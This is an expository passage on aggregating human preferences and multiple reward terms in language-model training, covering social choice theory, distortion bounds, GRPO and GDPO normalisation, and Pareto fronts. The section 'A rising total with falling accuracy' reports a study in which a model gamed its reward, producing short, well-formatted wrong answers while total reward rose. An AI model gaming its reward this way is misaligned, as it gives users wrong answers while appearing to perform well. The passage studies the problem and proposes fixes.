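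The reasoning is short. Describe each option by the list of utilities it gives to everyone. By the second condition, two options with the same list are equally good for society, so society's utility *W* depends only on the list. A coin flip between two options gives each person the average of their two utilities, and by the first condition it also gives society the average of its two values of *W*. The same holds for any other odds. A function that respects averages in this way has to be linear:

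$$W=\sum_i w_i u_i+\text{constant}$$

The theorem does not supply the weights *w_i*, and it guarantees that they are positive only under a stronger unanimity condition. Doubling Ben's utilities halves the weight they need to keep the social ranking the same, so someone still has to decide how much Ben counts relative to Ann.

People also dispute whether society should rank gambles as Harsanyi requires. Suppose Ann and Ben have an equal need for a kidney and only one is available. With equal weights, giving it to Ann, giving it to Ben and flipping a coin all have the same expected sum. The economist Peter Diamond objected that the coin flip is fairer because it gives both a chance. Anyone who agrees rejects the independence condition for society, even if they accept it for individuals.

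### When the model overrules everyone

The Borda theorem lets the developers choose any score for any answer. A real reward model also has to score answers that nobody has voted on, so it computes its scores from features of the text. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied a simple case in which the reward is a weighted sum of features, and so are the utilities behind each person's ranking. They asked whether reward fitting meets two requirements:

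- Pareto optimality, which is Arrow's unanimity condition.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if a single ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and some weighted sum of features can produce it, the fitted model should produce it too.

Ge and colleagues proved that Bradley–Terry fitting can fail both the majority and unanimity requirements, as can fitting with a wide class of other convex losses. Borda fails the majority requirement even when scores are unrestricted, but it always respects unanimity, so the unanimity failure comes from the limited features.

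A small example shows how a model can overrule a unanimous vote. Suppose answers have two features, clarity and formality. All 100 voters like clarity, but they care more about formality, which 80 want and 20 dislike. They compare three pairs:

| Pair | Difference | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| R and S | R is 2 units more formal | 80 for R |
| P and Q | P is 1 unit clearer, Q is 1 unit more formal | 80 for Q |
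| T and U | T is 0.1 units clearer | 100 for T |

An 80–20 vote corresponds to a score gap of 1.39. On the first pair alone, each unit of formality adds 0.69 to the score. Q is only one unit more formal than P, so formality accounts for half of the gap between them. The other half comes from a clarity weight of −0.69. Adding the unanimous votes for T only raises this weight to −0.32, and the model still scores U above T.

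In Ge and colleagues' proof, all pairs are compared equally often, so the problem isn't limited to selective comparisons like these. But the proof assumes fixed features, while developers usually adjust a reward model's features during training. Even so, more flexible formulas may not be enough. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) reports that Hollender and Kraiczy have shown that the failures persist when the reward is a polynomial of limited degree. The unanimity requirement holds if the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly, but the majority requirement can still fail.

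Ge and colleagues offer a rule that meets both requirements. It fills the ranking from the top, trying answers in order of how many majority contests they win. It accepts an answer only if a weighted sum of features can put it in that position without overruling a unanimous vote. Nasipuri and colleagues instead add a correction to individual answers' scores and look for the smallest total correction that satisfies the requirements. New answers have no correction and are scored by the weighted sum alone, so the method also penalises comparisons that the weighted sum gets wrong. On a real deliberation dataset with labels from individual annotators, this method produced 16.12% fewer violations than Bradley–Terry fitting with the same kind of reward.

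### How much average utility the votes can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how far a policy trained on votes can fall short of the best possible one. They define a method's distortion as the worst case, over all possible populations of users, of

$$\frac{\text{average utility of the best policy}}{\text{average utility of the learned policy}}$$

A distortion of 1 means that nothing is lost. Each user gives answers utilities between 0 and 1 and votes for A over B with probability σ(κ(*u_A* − *u_B*)). The constant κ (β in the original paper, but unrelated to the KL penalty) sets how reliably users choose what they prefer. At κ = 5, a user who values one answer at 1 and the other at 0 votes for the first 99.3% of the time.

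Using the same κ for everybody also lets the model compare people, by treating a more consistent voter as someone with more at stake. But a careful annotator may be more consistent than a hurried one who cares just as much.

Even with unlimited voters, some loss is unavoidable. Take κ = 5 and suppose about 20% of people value A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the other 80% value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The minority almost always votes for A, but the majority votes against it only 62% of the time because their preference is weak. As a result, A wins about half its votes, and so does every other answer. If each person votes once, the votes look like coin flips, so they can't show that A's average utility is 0.20 and the others' is 0.08.

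Gölz and colleagues prove that when each person votes once, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(\kappa)=\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

This bound is 1.08 at κ = 1 and 2.53 at κ = 5. Nash learning, which trains towards a Nash equilibrium policy, achieves it. The proof uses the fact that a Nash equilibrium policy wins at least half the votes against the policy with the highest average utility. A policy with less than 1/*D* of that utility could not.

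For RLHF the guarantees are weaker. When κ is large, the bounds are roughly as follows:

| Method | No limit on distance from the reference model | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible, one vote per person | κ/2 | κ/2 |
| Nash learning | κ/2 | κ/2 |
| RLHF | At least κ, at most κ²/4 | Can grow exponentially with κ, or without bound |

The exponential case needs three answers, A, B and C. Voters mostly see A or B compared with C, so the reward model fits those comparisons well but gets the comparison between A and B wrong. The reference model almost never produces C, and the KL limit keeps it rare, so the trained policy has to choose between A and B. The unbounded case arises if developers choose the answers in a pair jointly instead of drawing each one independently.

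This construction requires the voters to see a mix of answers very different from what the reference model writes. Developers often collect votes on answers from the reference model or a similar one, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do in that case. The bounds for Nash learning don't depend on which mix of answers the voters see.

### Voting strategically

People who know how the votes will be combined can sometimes get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences. In the example with 60 and 40 voters, the Borda count chooses B. Suppose the 60 who want A pretend to prefer C to B. B's total falls from 1.4 to 0.8 and C's rises to 1.0, so A wins with 1.2. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that reward models inherit this weakness from Borda. A paid annotator may have little reason to misreport, but a company or political group whose reputation depends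 on a chatbot's answers might have more.

Asking people how strongly they prefer an option gives them a simpler way to manipulate the result, since anyone can claim to care ten times as much. Wojtowicz and colleagues look for rules under which nobody gains by misreporting, whatever the others do. One such rule decides each question between two options separately and counts only how many people favour each side. Another is random dictatorship, which picks a person at random and follows their preferences. The person picked can only lose by lying, and if everyone agrees, they all get what they want. In the example, A would win 60% of the time and B 40%.

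Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that utilities are weighted sums of features and that the model chooses between two options at a time. They show that a single trained model can then give everyone the same expected utility as a random dictatorship, so developers don't have to pick a person at random for each question. But random dictatorship makes no use of compromise. Even if all 100 people thought B was nearly perfect, they would still get A 60% of the time.

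### What the other rules protect

To compare the rules, suppose we can measure the 100 people's preferences on a common scale. Everyone values their favourite at 1 and their last choice at 0, and the 60 who like A best value B at 0.2.

| Rule | Result | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count (standard fitting) | B | Broad acceptability | Depends on which other answers are sampled |
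| Maximal lottery (Nash learning) | A | Majority winners, whatever else is sampled | Can give a large minority nothing |
| Highest average utility | A | Total benefit | Needs strengths that people can exaggerate |
| Max-min across groups | A 44%, B 56% | The worst-off group | Ignores the size of groups |
| Random dictatorship | A 60%, B 40% | Honest voting | Ignores compromise |
| Separate policy for each group | A for the 60, B for the 40 | Each group's own choice | Needs to know who belongs to which group |

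Without a KL limit, Nash learning trains towards a policy that voting theorists call a maximal lottery. When one answer beats every other by a majority, as A does here, the lottery always chooses it, and would do so even if the vote were 51 to 49.

Max-min maximises the average utility of whichever group does worst. Mixing A and B in the proportions shown gives both groups an average of 0.56, while always choosing A gives the 40 people in the second group 0. Max-min would choose the same mixture if the second group had only one member, and the result would then depend on how accurately that person's utilities were estimated. Wojtowicz and colleagues treat max-min as a special case of a more flexible objective, which maximises average utility while guaranteeing each person or group a minimum. Guaranteeing the group of 40 an average of 0.3 would mean choosing B 30% of the time, and would lower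 the overall average from 0.60 to 0.58.

Power means offer another middle way. If *w_i* is a group's share of the population and *u_i* its utility, the power mean is

$$M_p=\Big(\sum_i w_i\,u_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, it gives more weight to low utilities, and as *p* goes to minus infinity, it approaches the minimum. At *p* = 1, A scores 0.60 and B 0.52. At *p* = 0.5, A scores 0.36 and B 0.45, so B wins. Power means also require utilities with a meaningful zero. If we add 1 to everybody's utilities, A wins again at *p* = 0.5, although nobody's preferences have changed.

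Separate policies avoid much of the conflict, because two people who ask a chatbot the same question don't have to get the same answer. But people belong to several groups at once. With ten overlapping groups there can be over a thousand combinations, most with too few members to learn from. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) instead keep one policy for each group and give each user a weighted mixture of the policies for their groups. After each vote, the algorithm updates the policies and weights of every group the voter belongs to. They prove that the result approaches Gölz and colleagues' best possible distortion in every group at once. However, to reach a given error bound for a group that makes up 1% of the population, the algorithm needs roughly 100 times as many votes in total as it would need for the population as a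 whole.

Brodkey and colleagues tested this on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They simulated one comparison per person from the ratings, trained policies on the comparisons alone, and used the ratings of held-out people to measure distortion in six overlapping groups. Their method's average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.12 for choosing a coffee at random and 1.28 for Nash learning with one policy for everyone. The single policy raised average utility across the population but made several groups worse off than random choice did.

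In a second test, an AI model rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while role-playing as people of different ages and backgrounds. The worst-group distortion was 1.07 with separate policies and 1.36 with Nash learning. Random choice did much worse here, at 1.74, partly because two of the answers were false.

These losses are far smaller than the worst-case bounds allow. In the main tests, the simulated voters always chose the option they had rated higher, a case for which the theory gives no guarantee. But there were only four coffees, the votes were simulated, and Brodkey and colleagues chose the coffee groups by judgement after looking at some of the data. The guarantee also covers only groups named before training.

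Separate policies don't work for decisions that everyone has to share. Wojtowicz and colleagues apply their framework to people's preferences about who should receive a kidney and how a charity should distribute food. A model that makes such decisions can't give the 60 one outcome and the 40 another, so its developers still have to choose a rule for combining the two groups' preferences.

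## Weights and scales when reward terms are summed

Adding up people's utilities requires a common scale, and adding up reward terms does too. The usual formula is

$$R=\sum_i w_i\,r_i$$

where *r_i* is an answer's score on term *i* and *w_i* is the weight the developers gave that term. On paper, the weights are rates of exchange. With weights of 1 and 0.5, a gain of two units on the second term makes up for a loss of one unit on the first.

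The effect of a weight depends on the units and range the developers chose for its term. A penalty of 0.001 per token (the fragments of words that models read and write) is the same as a penalty of 1 per thousand tokens, although one weight is a thousand times the other. In a common reward for teaching models to call software tools, correctness runs from −3 to 3 and format is 0 or 1. With both weights at 1, getting the format right adds a sixth as much reward as going from the worst tool call to the best. If the developers rescaled correctness to run from 0 to 1 and kept the same weights, the two would add the same amount.

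Fixing the units of the reward terms sets the rate of exchange between them, but each term's effect on the ranking of answers also depends on how much its scores vary. Suppose a course grade is the average of an oral exam, on which everyone scores between 68 and 72, and a written exam, on which marks run from 30 to 90. A mark counts the same in both exams, but the written exam almost entirely determines the ranking.

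### Spread decides influence

GRPO compares answers within a group, so a term can affect training only as far as the answers differ on it. If the terms vary independently, the correlation between term *k* and the total is

$$\mathrm{corr}(r_k,R)=\frac{w_k\sigma_k}{\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2\sigma_j^2}}$$

where σ_k is the standard deviation of term *k* in the group. The weight and the spread enter as a product. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves that GRPO's advantages follow the terms with higher variance more closely, and illustrates it with two terms whose variances are 1 and 5. With equal weights and independent terms, their correlations with the total would be 0.41 and 0.91. The spread also changes during training. Once every answer has the right format, the format term has no spread and no influence, whatever its weight.

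Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, trained models on mathematics without an answer key, using a reward with two terms. One was the share of sampled answers that agreed with a given answer, which lies between 0 and 1. The other was the model's confidence in each word it wrote, measured on a scale that depends on the size of its vocabulary. When they added the two before normalising, confidence dominated the updates by roughly a factor of ten and agreement had almost no effect. This is a problem because models they trained on confidence alone ended up writing templates of about 100 tokens.

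### Normalising the total or each term

GRPO normalises only the total. Suppose a group has two answers and there are two pass-or-fail terms. If one answer passes nothing and the other passes one term, the totals are (0, 1) and the advantages are (−0.71, 0.71). If the second answer passes both terms, the totals are (0, 2), but the advantages are still (−0.71, 0.71). The gap between the totals doubles and so does the standard deviation, so the ratio stays the same. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by *G* − 1. Dividing by *G* would give ±1 in both cases.)

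Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA, proposed normalising each term before adding:

$$A_i=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i}-\mathrm{mean}(r_k)}{\mathrm{std}(r_k)}$$

*r_{k,i}* is the score of answer *i* on term *k*, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over that term's scores in the group. In the first case only one term differs between the answers, so the advantages are (−0.71, 0.71). In the second case both terms differ and each contributes ±0.71, so the advantages are (−1.41, 1.41). A final step rescales the advantages over the whole training batch so adding more terms doesn't make the updates larger.

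Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, would also separate these two cases. But it would still treat answers with equal totals alike, as *BalCapRL* (2026) proves GRPO does for any weighted sum. Per-term normalisation usually separates such answers, though less often than Liu and colleagues suggest. In their example, two answers pass only the first term and a third passes only the second, and they say that GDPO gives non-zero advantages. Each term's advantages are non-zero, but for every answer the two are opposite in sign and equal in size, so they cancel when the terms have equal weights.

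GDPO usually did better than GRPO in Liu and colleagues' experiments. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call tools, its average accuracy over five runs was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. It used the correct format 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. When they used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, the model never learned the format. *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (Zheng, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on a newer version of the test and also found higher accuracy with GDPO, at 50.4% against 48.5%.

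The difference was larger in mathematics, where Liu and colleagues used one reward for correct answers and another for answers of at most 4,000 tokens. Before training, the smallest of their three models solved 29.8% of AIME problems, and 91.5% of its answers were over the limit. GRPO cut the share of overlong answers to 10.8% but lowered accuracy to 23.1%, while GDPO cut it to 6.5% with accuracy at 29.4%. GRPO was slightly more accurate on some easier tests with larger models, so the paper's claim that GDPO "consistently outperforms" it is a little too strong.

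In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) used GDPO to train an image generator on two reward terms, faithfulness to the prompt and a preference score that mainly reflects how the image looks. Training on either term alone lowered the other. Training on both raised faithfulness by 10.5% and the preference score by 3.5%.

### Lowering a weight may change nothing

Liu and colleagues also tested whether developers can steer a model by changing the weights. With the weight on correctness fixed at 1, lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points under either method. The share clearly rose only at 0.25. They attribute this to length being much easier to improve than correctness, so the model improves it first at almost any weight. They got more predictable results with a kind of gate, giving the length reward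 only when the answer was correct.

Two further reasons follow from the arithmetic. If a model can shorten an answer without making it worse, any positive weight on length favours the shorter answer. The weight only matters when the two terms conflict. Under GRPO, moreover, a weight can cancel completely. Suppose all the answers in a group are wrong and only some are short. The total then varies only with length, and

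$$\frac{w\,r_i-\mathrm{mean}(w\,r)}{\mathrm{std}(w\,r)}=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

for every positive *w*. A length weight of 0.01 has the same effect on this group as a length weight of 1. GDPO's final rescaling covers the whole batch, so the weight doesn't cancel there, and the cancellation can't explain why GDPO also responded so little.

### The weights that normalising imposes

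Normalising each term also replaces the developers' rate of exchange with another one. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, show that if the standard deviations are treated as constants, GDPO gives a raw point on term *k* of prompt *x* the weight

$$\frac{w_k}{\sigma_k(x)}$$

Adding the raw terms first keeps the stated rate of exchange. Normalising first makes a point worth more wherever the answers differ less.

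For pass-or-fail terms the change is modest. In groups of four, the standard deviation is 0.50 or 0.58 whenever the answers differ at all. In groups of sixteen, a term that one answer passes has a standard deviation of 0.25, and a term that eight pass has 0.52, so the rarer success counts about twice as much. Even a modest change can affect which answer comes first. In this invented group of four, both terms have a weight of 1, and the last column leaves out GDPO's final rescaling:

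| Answer | Correct | Format | Total | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.50 | −1.37 |

GRPO treats A, B and C alike. GDPO distinguishes between them, but it ranks a wrong answer first because that was the only answer in the right format.

Normalising each reward term before summing can drastically change how much a graded term counts. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 for correctness and 0.70 for style, while a wrong answer scores 0 and 0.71. The raw totals are 1.70 and 0.71, so the correct answer wins. After per-term normalisation, the correct answer gets +0.71 for correctness and −0.71 for style, and the two answers tie. The 0.01 difference in style, which may be noise, now counts as much as the difference in correctness.

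*DVAO* (2026) therefore gives more weight to terms that vary more within a group, on the grounds that small variations are mostly noise. Multiplying a normalised term by its standard deviation gives back the raw difference, so this partly restores the scales that GDPO was meant to remove. Neither method is neutral, because a small spread can mean that a term is noisy, that nearly every answer already passes, or that the developers chose a narrow scale.

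Normalisation within each group also leaves a difference between groups. A pass-or-fail term counts only in groups with both passes and failures. If each answer passes with probability *p*, the chance that a group of *G* answers is mixed in this way is

$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

In groups of four, a term with a 50% pass rate varies within 88% of groups, and a term with a 2% pass rate varies within 8%. Zheng and colleagues show that a term's total signal over a batch, measured by its squared advantages, is proportional to the share of groups in which it varies. The term with the 50% pass rate therefore supplies about eleven times as much signal as the other, even though GDPO has normalised both. Their correction multiplies the term that varies less often by the square root of that ratio, here about 3.4, up to a cap. With the correction, the format reward reached 0.8 in 14 or 15 steps, compared with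 19 for GDPO and 34 for GRPO. Final accuracy was within one percentage point of GDPO's. A term with a 98% pass rate varies as rarely as one with a 2% pass rate, so the correction also strengthens terms that the model has nearly mastered.

### Terms that overlap

Two terms that rise and fall together share part of what they measure, and a sum counts the shared part twice. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 1 and length a weight of 0.3, both are normalised to unit variance, and their correlation is 0.5. Each term's covariance with the total is its own weight plus the other weight times the correlation, which gives 1.15 for accuracy and 0.80 for length. Length has 30% of accuracy's weight, but its covariance with the total is about 70% as large.

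Olaleye and colleagues point out that this is an error only on some readings of the weights. If the developers value accuracy and length each for its own sake, an answer that improves both should earn both rewards. If they meant the 0.3 to apply only to what length adds beyond accuracy, the sum gives length too much weight. In that case, Olaleye and colleagues remove the correlation between the terms before applying the weights.

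That remedy can make a weight negative. With two terms weighted *a* > *b*, the lighter term's weight changes sign when the correlation exceeds

$$\frac{2ab}{a^2+b^2}$$

For weights of 1 and 0.3, the threshold is 0.55. In a mathematics run where correctness and format had a correlation of about 0.98, the method trained the model to avoid the format, and the format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13. In tool calling with three reward terms, the method earned 3.8% more reward than GDPO during training but had slightly lower accuracy on new problems.

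Per-term normalisation may work badly when terms are correlated. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), Verma describes four runs of his own version on a search agent with five terms, including accuracy, grounding in sources and cost. None beat his earlier method, which added the terms behind a correctness gate. He attributes this to correlation, since an agent that searches well also grounds its answers better and spends more, so the separate signals partly cancel. But one run crashed and another ran out of memory, so the results are weak evidence for that explanation.

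### A rising total with falling accuracy

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, recorded a case in which the total reward rose while its most important term, accuracy, fell sharply. They used GRPO to train a model on mathematics problems, with rewards for accuracy, format and length each weighted 1. Between steps 35 and 40, the average total rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The combined format and length rewards must therefore have risen from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2, as the model learned to write short, well-formatted answers that were mostly wrong.

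Yuan and colleagues describe profile aliasing, in which different reward profiles add up to the same total. Each profile lists the rewards for correctness, format and length, in that order. A correct answer that is badly formatted and too long has the profile [1, 0, 0], and a wrong, overlong answer in the right format has [0, 1, 0], so both score 1. In the run itself, a short, well-formatted but wrong answer [0, 1, 1] scored 2 and beat the correct one.

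The second stage is shortcut lock-in. As correct answers become rarer, more groups contain none, and in those groups format and length alone determine the advantage. If all problems were equally hard, about 9% of groups of eight would have no correct answer at an accuracy of 0.258, and 47% would have none at an accuracy of 0.090. The model therefore gets less and less training on accuracy, the term it most needs to improve, even though [1, 1, 1] still has the highest total.

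Their remedy, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), recalculates the weights during training from three quantities for each term:

$$S_i=\log\!\big(1+e^{k_s(\bar\mu-\mu_i)}\big),\qquad V_i=1+\lambda\frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i},\qquad P_i=\log\!\big(1+e^{-k_p\Delta_i}\big)$$

Here μ_i is the term's recent average, μ̄ is the mean of those averages over all terms, σ_i is the term's standard deviation and Δ_i is its latest change. *S* is large for a term that lags behind the others, *V* for one that is unstable, and *P* for one that has stalled or is getting worse. The constants *k_s*, λ and *k_p* set how strongly each quantity counts. With *K* terms, the new weight is

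$$w_i=K\,\frac{S_iV_iP_i}{\sum_j S_jV_jP_j}$$

so the weights always average 1. As an illustration, take the averages at step 40, split the remaining reward evenly between format and length, treat all three terms as pass-or-fail and assume that they have stopped changing. With the default constants (5, 1 and 5), accuracy gets a weight of about 2.87 and the other two get about 0.06 each. A correct but untidy answer then scores 2.87, and the short, tidy, wrong answer scores 0.13.

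The results below are for one model, Qwen3-4B, and are averaged over three mathematics tests. DRBO is an earlier method, and the version shown raises the weights of the terms that are improving fastest.

| | Accuracy | Format | Length | Equal average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| DRBO | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 80.7 |
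| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

Training with fixed weights made the model much worse at mathematics. Yet that model has a higher equal average in the last column than the AMRP model, 75.4 to 66.8, because the average adds up the results in the same way as the reward that caused the problem. Accuracy would have to count at least 2.1 times as much as each of the other terms for AMRP to score higher than fixed weights, and 5.4 times as much for it to score higher than DRBO. Someone who needs correct answers may well accept giving accuracy that much weight, but a developer whose software can't read badly formatted answers may not.

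The collapse depended on the training algorithm as well as the sum. With the same equal weights, Yuan and colleagues got 52.5% accuracy with GDPO and 54.3% with PPO, which doesn't compare answers within a group. Adaptive weights raised these to 57.2% and 57.8%, much smaller gains than under GRPO.

Better fixed weights helped only partly. Weighting accuracy twice as heavily as format or length raised GRPO's accuracy from 37.5% to 45.9%. AMRP reached 60.7% without this preference and 60.2% with it. AMRP responds mainly to which term is behind, and a term can be behind because it is hard, its scorer is strict or it conflicts with something more important. Using AMRP therefore assumes that the developers want the term to catch up in every case.

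### When a judge is surer about some criteria

A weight can also lose its meaning before any normalisation, when an AI judge scores an answer against a list of criteria. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used judges that say "yes" or "no" to whether an answer meets a criterion. The score *D_k* for criterion *k* is the log probability of "yes" minus the log probability of "no", so it is higher when the judge is more confident that the answer meets the criterion.

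Let *Y_k* be 1 if the answer really meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The reward gain Δ_k is the average score of answers that meet the criterion minus the average score of those that don't. If *a_k* is the average score of answers that fail, any score can be written as

$$D_k=a_k+\Delta_kY_k+\varepsilon_k$$

where ε_k is the judge's error on that answer. Putting this into the weighted sum gives

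$$R=\sum_k w_ka_k+\sum_k w_k\Delta_kY_k+\sum_k w_k\varepsilon_k$$

The first part is the same for every answer to the prompt. In the second part, meeting criterion *k* adds *w_k*Δ_k to the reward, so the effective weight is the stated weight times the judge's confidence. With the small judge Mistral-7B on the PointRubric dataset, Δ_k had a mean of 22.0 and a standard deviation of 9.3. If two criteria had the same stated weight, one with Δ_k one standard deviation above the mean would count about 2.5 times as much as one with Δ_k one standard deviation below.

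Suppose a question about a medicine has three equally weighted criteria. The judge is confident about whether the answer states the maximum dose, so meeting that criterion adds 30 to the score. It is less confident about whether the answer has a warm tone and a clear structure, so those add 10 each. Ignoring errors, an answer that meets only the dose criterion scores 30 and beats an answer that meets only the other two, which scores 20.

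Correcting the scores by subtracting *a_k* and dividing by Δ_k gives every criterion a gain of 1, but it can make the rankings worse. When Fan and colleagues did this using the true labels, which developers wouldn't normally have, the share of groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. Dividing by the gain also divides the judge's error, so a typical error of 5 on every criterion becomes 0.17 on the dose and 0.5 on tone. This enlarges errors on vague criteria relative to errors on precise ones, much as GDPO enlarges small differences in style.

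Unequal gains can also help, when the answer that meets more criteria meets those the judge scores with high confidence. The raw scores put 99.0% of pairs in the right order when the imbalance favoured the better answer, and 86.4% when it favoured the worse one. Fan and colleagues therefore limit extreme scores instead of equalising the gains. For each group of answers, their method finds a typical low score and a typical high score, and moves any score outside that range to the nearer end. This raised the share of perfectly ranked groups to 77.2%. Using the raw scores from a stronger judge than Mistral-7B raised it to 84.9%.

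In all these figures, the "true" ranking orders answers by how many criteria they meet. The study therefore tests how faithfully a reward reproduces that ranking, which may differ from a ranking by quality. In the medicine example, ranking the dose-only answer higher would count as an error, although a patient might well prefer that answer. The study also found that using the dataset's own importance weights lowered ranking accuracy in four of ten settings, but this finding has the same limit. The "true" ranking counts an essential criterion and a trivial one equally, so weights that correctly reflect importance will sometimes disagree with it.

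## What a weighted sum cannot express, and the other ways to combine terms

Better weights and scales don't help if adding is the wrong way to combine the terms. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out when adding is right in their 1976 textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. Their sum is more flexible than the usual reward formula, because each score can first pass through a function of its own:

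$$V=\sum_i w_i\,u_i(r_i)$$

When outcomes are certain and there are three or more terms, the main condition is that how a person trades off any two terms doesn't depend on the levels of the others. Gambles need a stronger condition, additive independence, which means that the person's preferences depend only on the odds of each score on each term, not on which scores occur together.

Suppose someone asks for the maximum dose of a medicine, and the answers are scored on correctness and clarity. A clear correct answer is best, followed by a muddled correct one. But a clear wrong answer is worse than a muddled wrong one, because the reader is more likely to act on it. In a weighted sum, a positive weight on clarity puts the two wrong answers in the wrong order, and a negative weight misorders the two correct ones. Transforming the clarity score doesn't help, because clarity should raise the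 score of a correct answer and lower that of a wrong one. Adding a product of the two terms can fix this. If each term is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, then correctness − 0.2 × clarity + 0.5 × correctness × clarity gives the four answers, from best to worst, scores of 1.3, 1, 0 and −0.2.

Additive independence can fail even when more of each term is always better. Suppose half of one model's answers are both correct and readable, and the other half are neither. Half of a second model's answers are correct but unreadable, and the other half are readable but wrong. Both models are correct half the time and readable half the time, so any weighted sum of the two scores gives them the same average. But a user who needs answers that are both correct and readable can use half of the first model's answers and none of the second's.

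### The Pareto front

An option is on the Pareto front if no other option is at least as good on every term and better on at least one. If the only options are three answers that score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on helpfulness and harmlessness, all three are on the front. With a weight of *w* on helpfulness and 1 − *w* on harmlessness, their totals are *w*, 1 − *w* and 0.45. One of the first two totals is always at least 0.5, so no weights select the balanced answer. Maximising the lower of the two scores does select it, because its lower score is 0.45 and the other answers' lower scores are 0.

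A graph with helpfulness on one axis and harmlessness on the other shows why. All points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line, and maximising the total means sliding that line outwards until it touches the last available option. The balanced answer lies in a dent, behind the line that joins the other two answers, so the sliding line never touches it last. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, call such dents concave regions of the front. An answer at (0.55, 0.55) would lie beyond the line joining the other two, and any *w* between 0.45 and 0.55 would select it.

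Dents also make weights hard to tune. As *w* passes 0.5 in the example, the best choice jumps from the harmless extreme to the helpful extreme. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley say the relationship between weights and results is often highly non-linear. In their work on avoiding side effects, tuning for a safe policy took much more time and effort on some problems when the agent had a single combined reward.

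A policy that randomises, giving the first answer half the time and the second half the time, scores (0.5, 0.5) on average, which beats (0.45, 0.45) on both terms. Once policies can randomise, the front of average scores never curves inward, and every point on it is optimal for some weights. *Efficient Preference Alignment via Pareto Exploration* (Liu, Kong and Zhang, 2026) fits the weights of robot rewards to human preferences and describes the best policies for all weights as forming the Pareto front, which is reasonable for average scores. But the weighted sum still doesn't select the even mixture, because at equal weights the mixture ties with always giving the first answer and with always giving the second.

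But nobody receives the average. Under the random policy, each user gets an answer that is either fully helpful and harmful or harmless and useless. The difference lies in where we take the minimum:

$$\min\big(\mathbb{E}[h],\,\mathbb{E}[s]\big)\qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\min(h,s)\big]$$

Here *h* is helpfulness, *s* is harmlessness and 𝔼 is the average over answers. The random policy scores 0.5 on the first measure and 0 on the second, while always giving the balanced answer scores 0.45 on both. Averages are a poor guide when each user needs both qualities in the same answer, but they are fine for something like compute use, where an answer that uses little makes up for one that uses a lot.

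A KL penalty reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Under the penalty, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its probability in the reference model times *e* to the power of reward/β. If the reference model gives the three answers equal probability and β is 0.1, the best policy for an equally weighted sum gives the balanced answer 23% of the time. Using the smaller of the two terms as the reward raises this to 98%.

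### The dispute over a single reward

In "Reward is enough" (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of a scalar reward, meaning a single number. They accepted that an agent may have several aims, but wrote that a scalar "can represent weighted combinations of objectives". They also argued that a method for the general problem of maximising reward would solve special cases such as multi-objective learning. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley recall Sutton telling them in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

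Vamplew and colleagues reply that weighted sums miss solutions on the concave parts of the Pareto front, and that no scalar can represent a strict order of priority. They also argue that using multiple rewards is the more general approach, since a single reward is the case in which the number of rewards is one. An agent that has learned only from the total must learn again when the weights change, whereas one that has kept the terms separate can recombine them almost at once. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley acknowledge that keeping the terms separate requires more computation and that the algorithms for it are less mature.

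Some of this dispute comes from confusing the claim that a score should be one number with the claim that it should be a weighted sum. If a person can rank a finite set of answers, we can always assign numbers that reproduce the ranking. The minimum of two scores is also a single number, but it isn't a weighted sum. The dents are therefore an objection to adding scores, and a chatbot developer can avoid them while still giving each answer one score. Strict priority is impossible to represent with a single number only when the scores vary continuously. With pass-or-fail terms, a weighted sum with large enough weights reproduces it. The point about changing priorities seems stronger to me, because it holds even if the current formula is exactly right.

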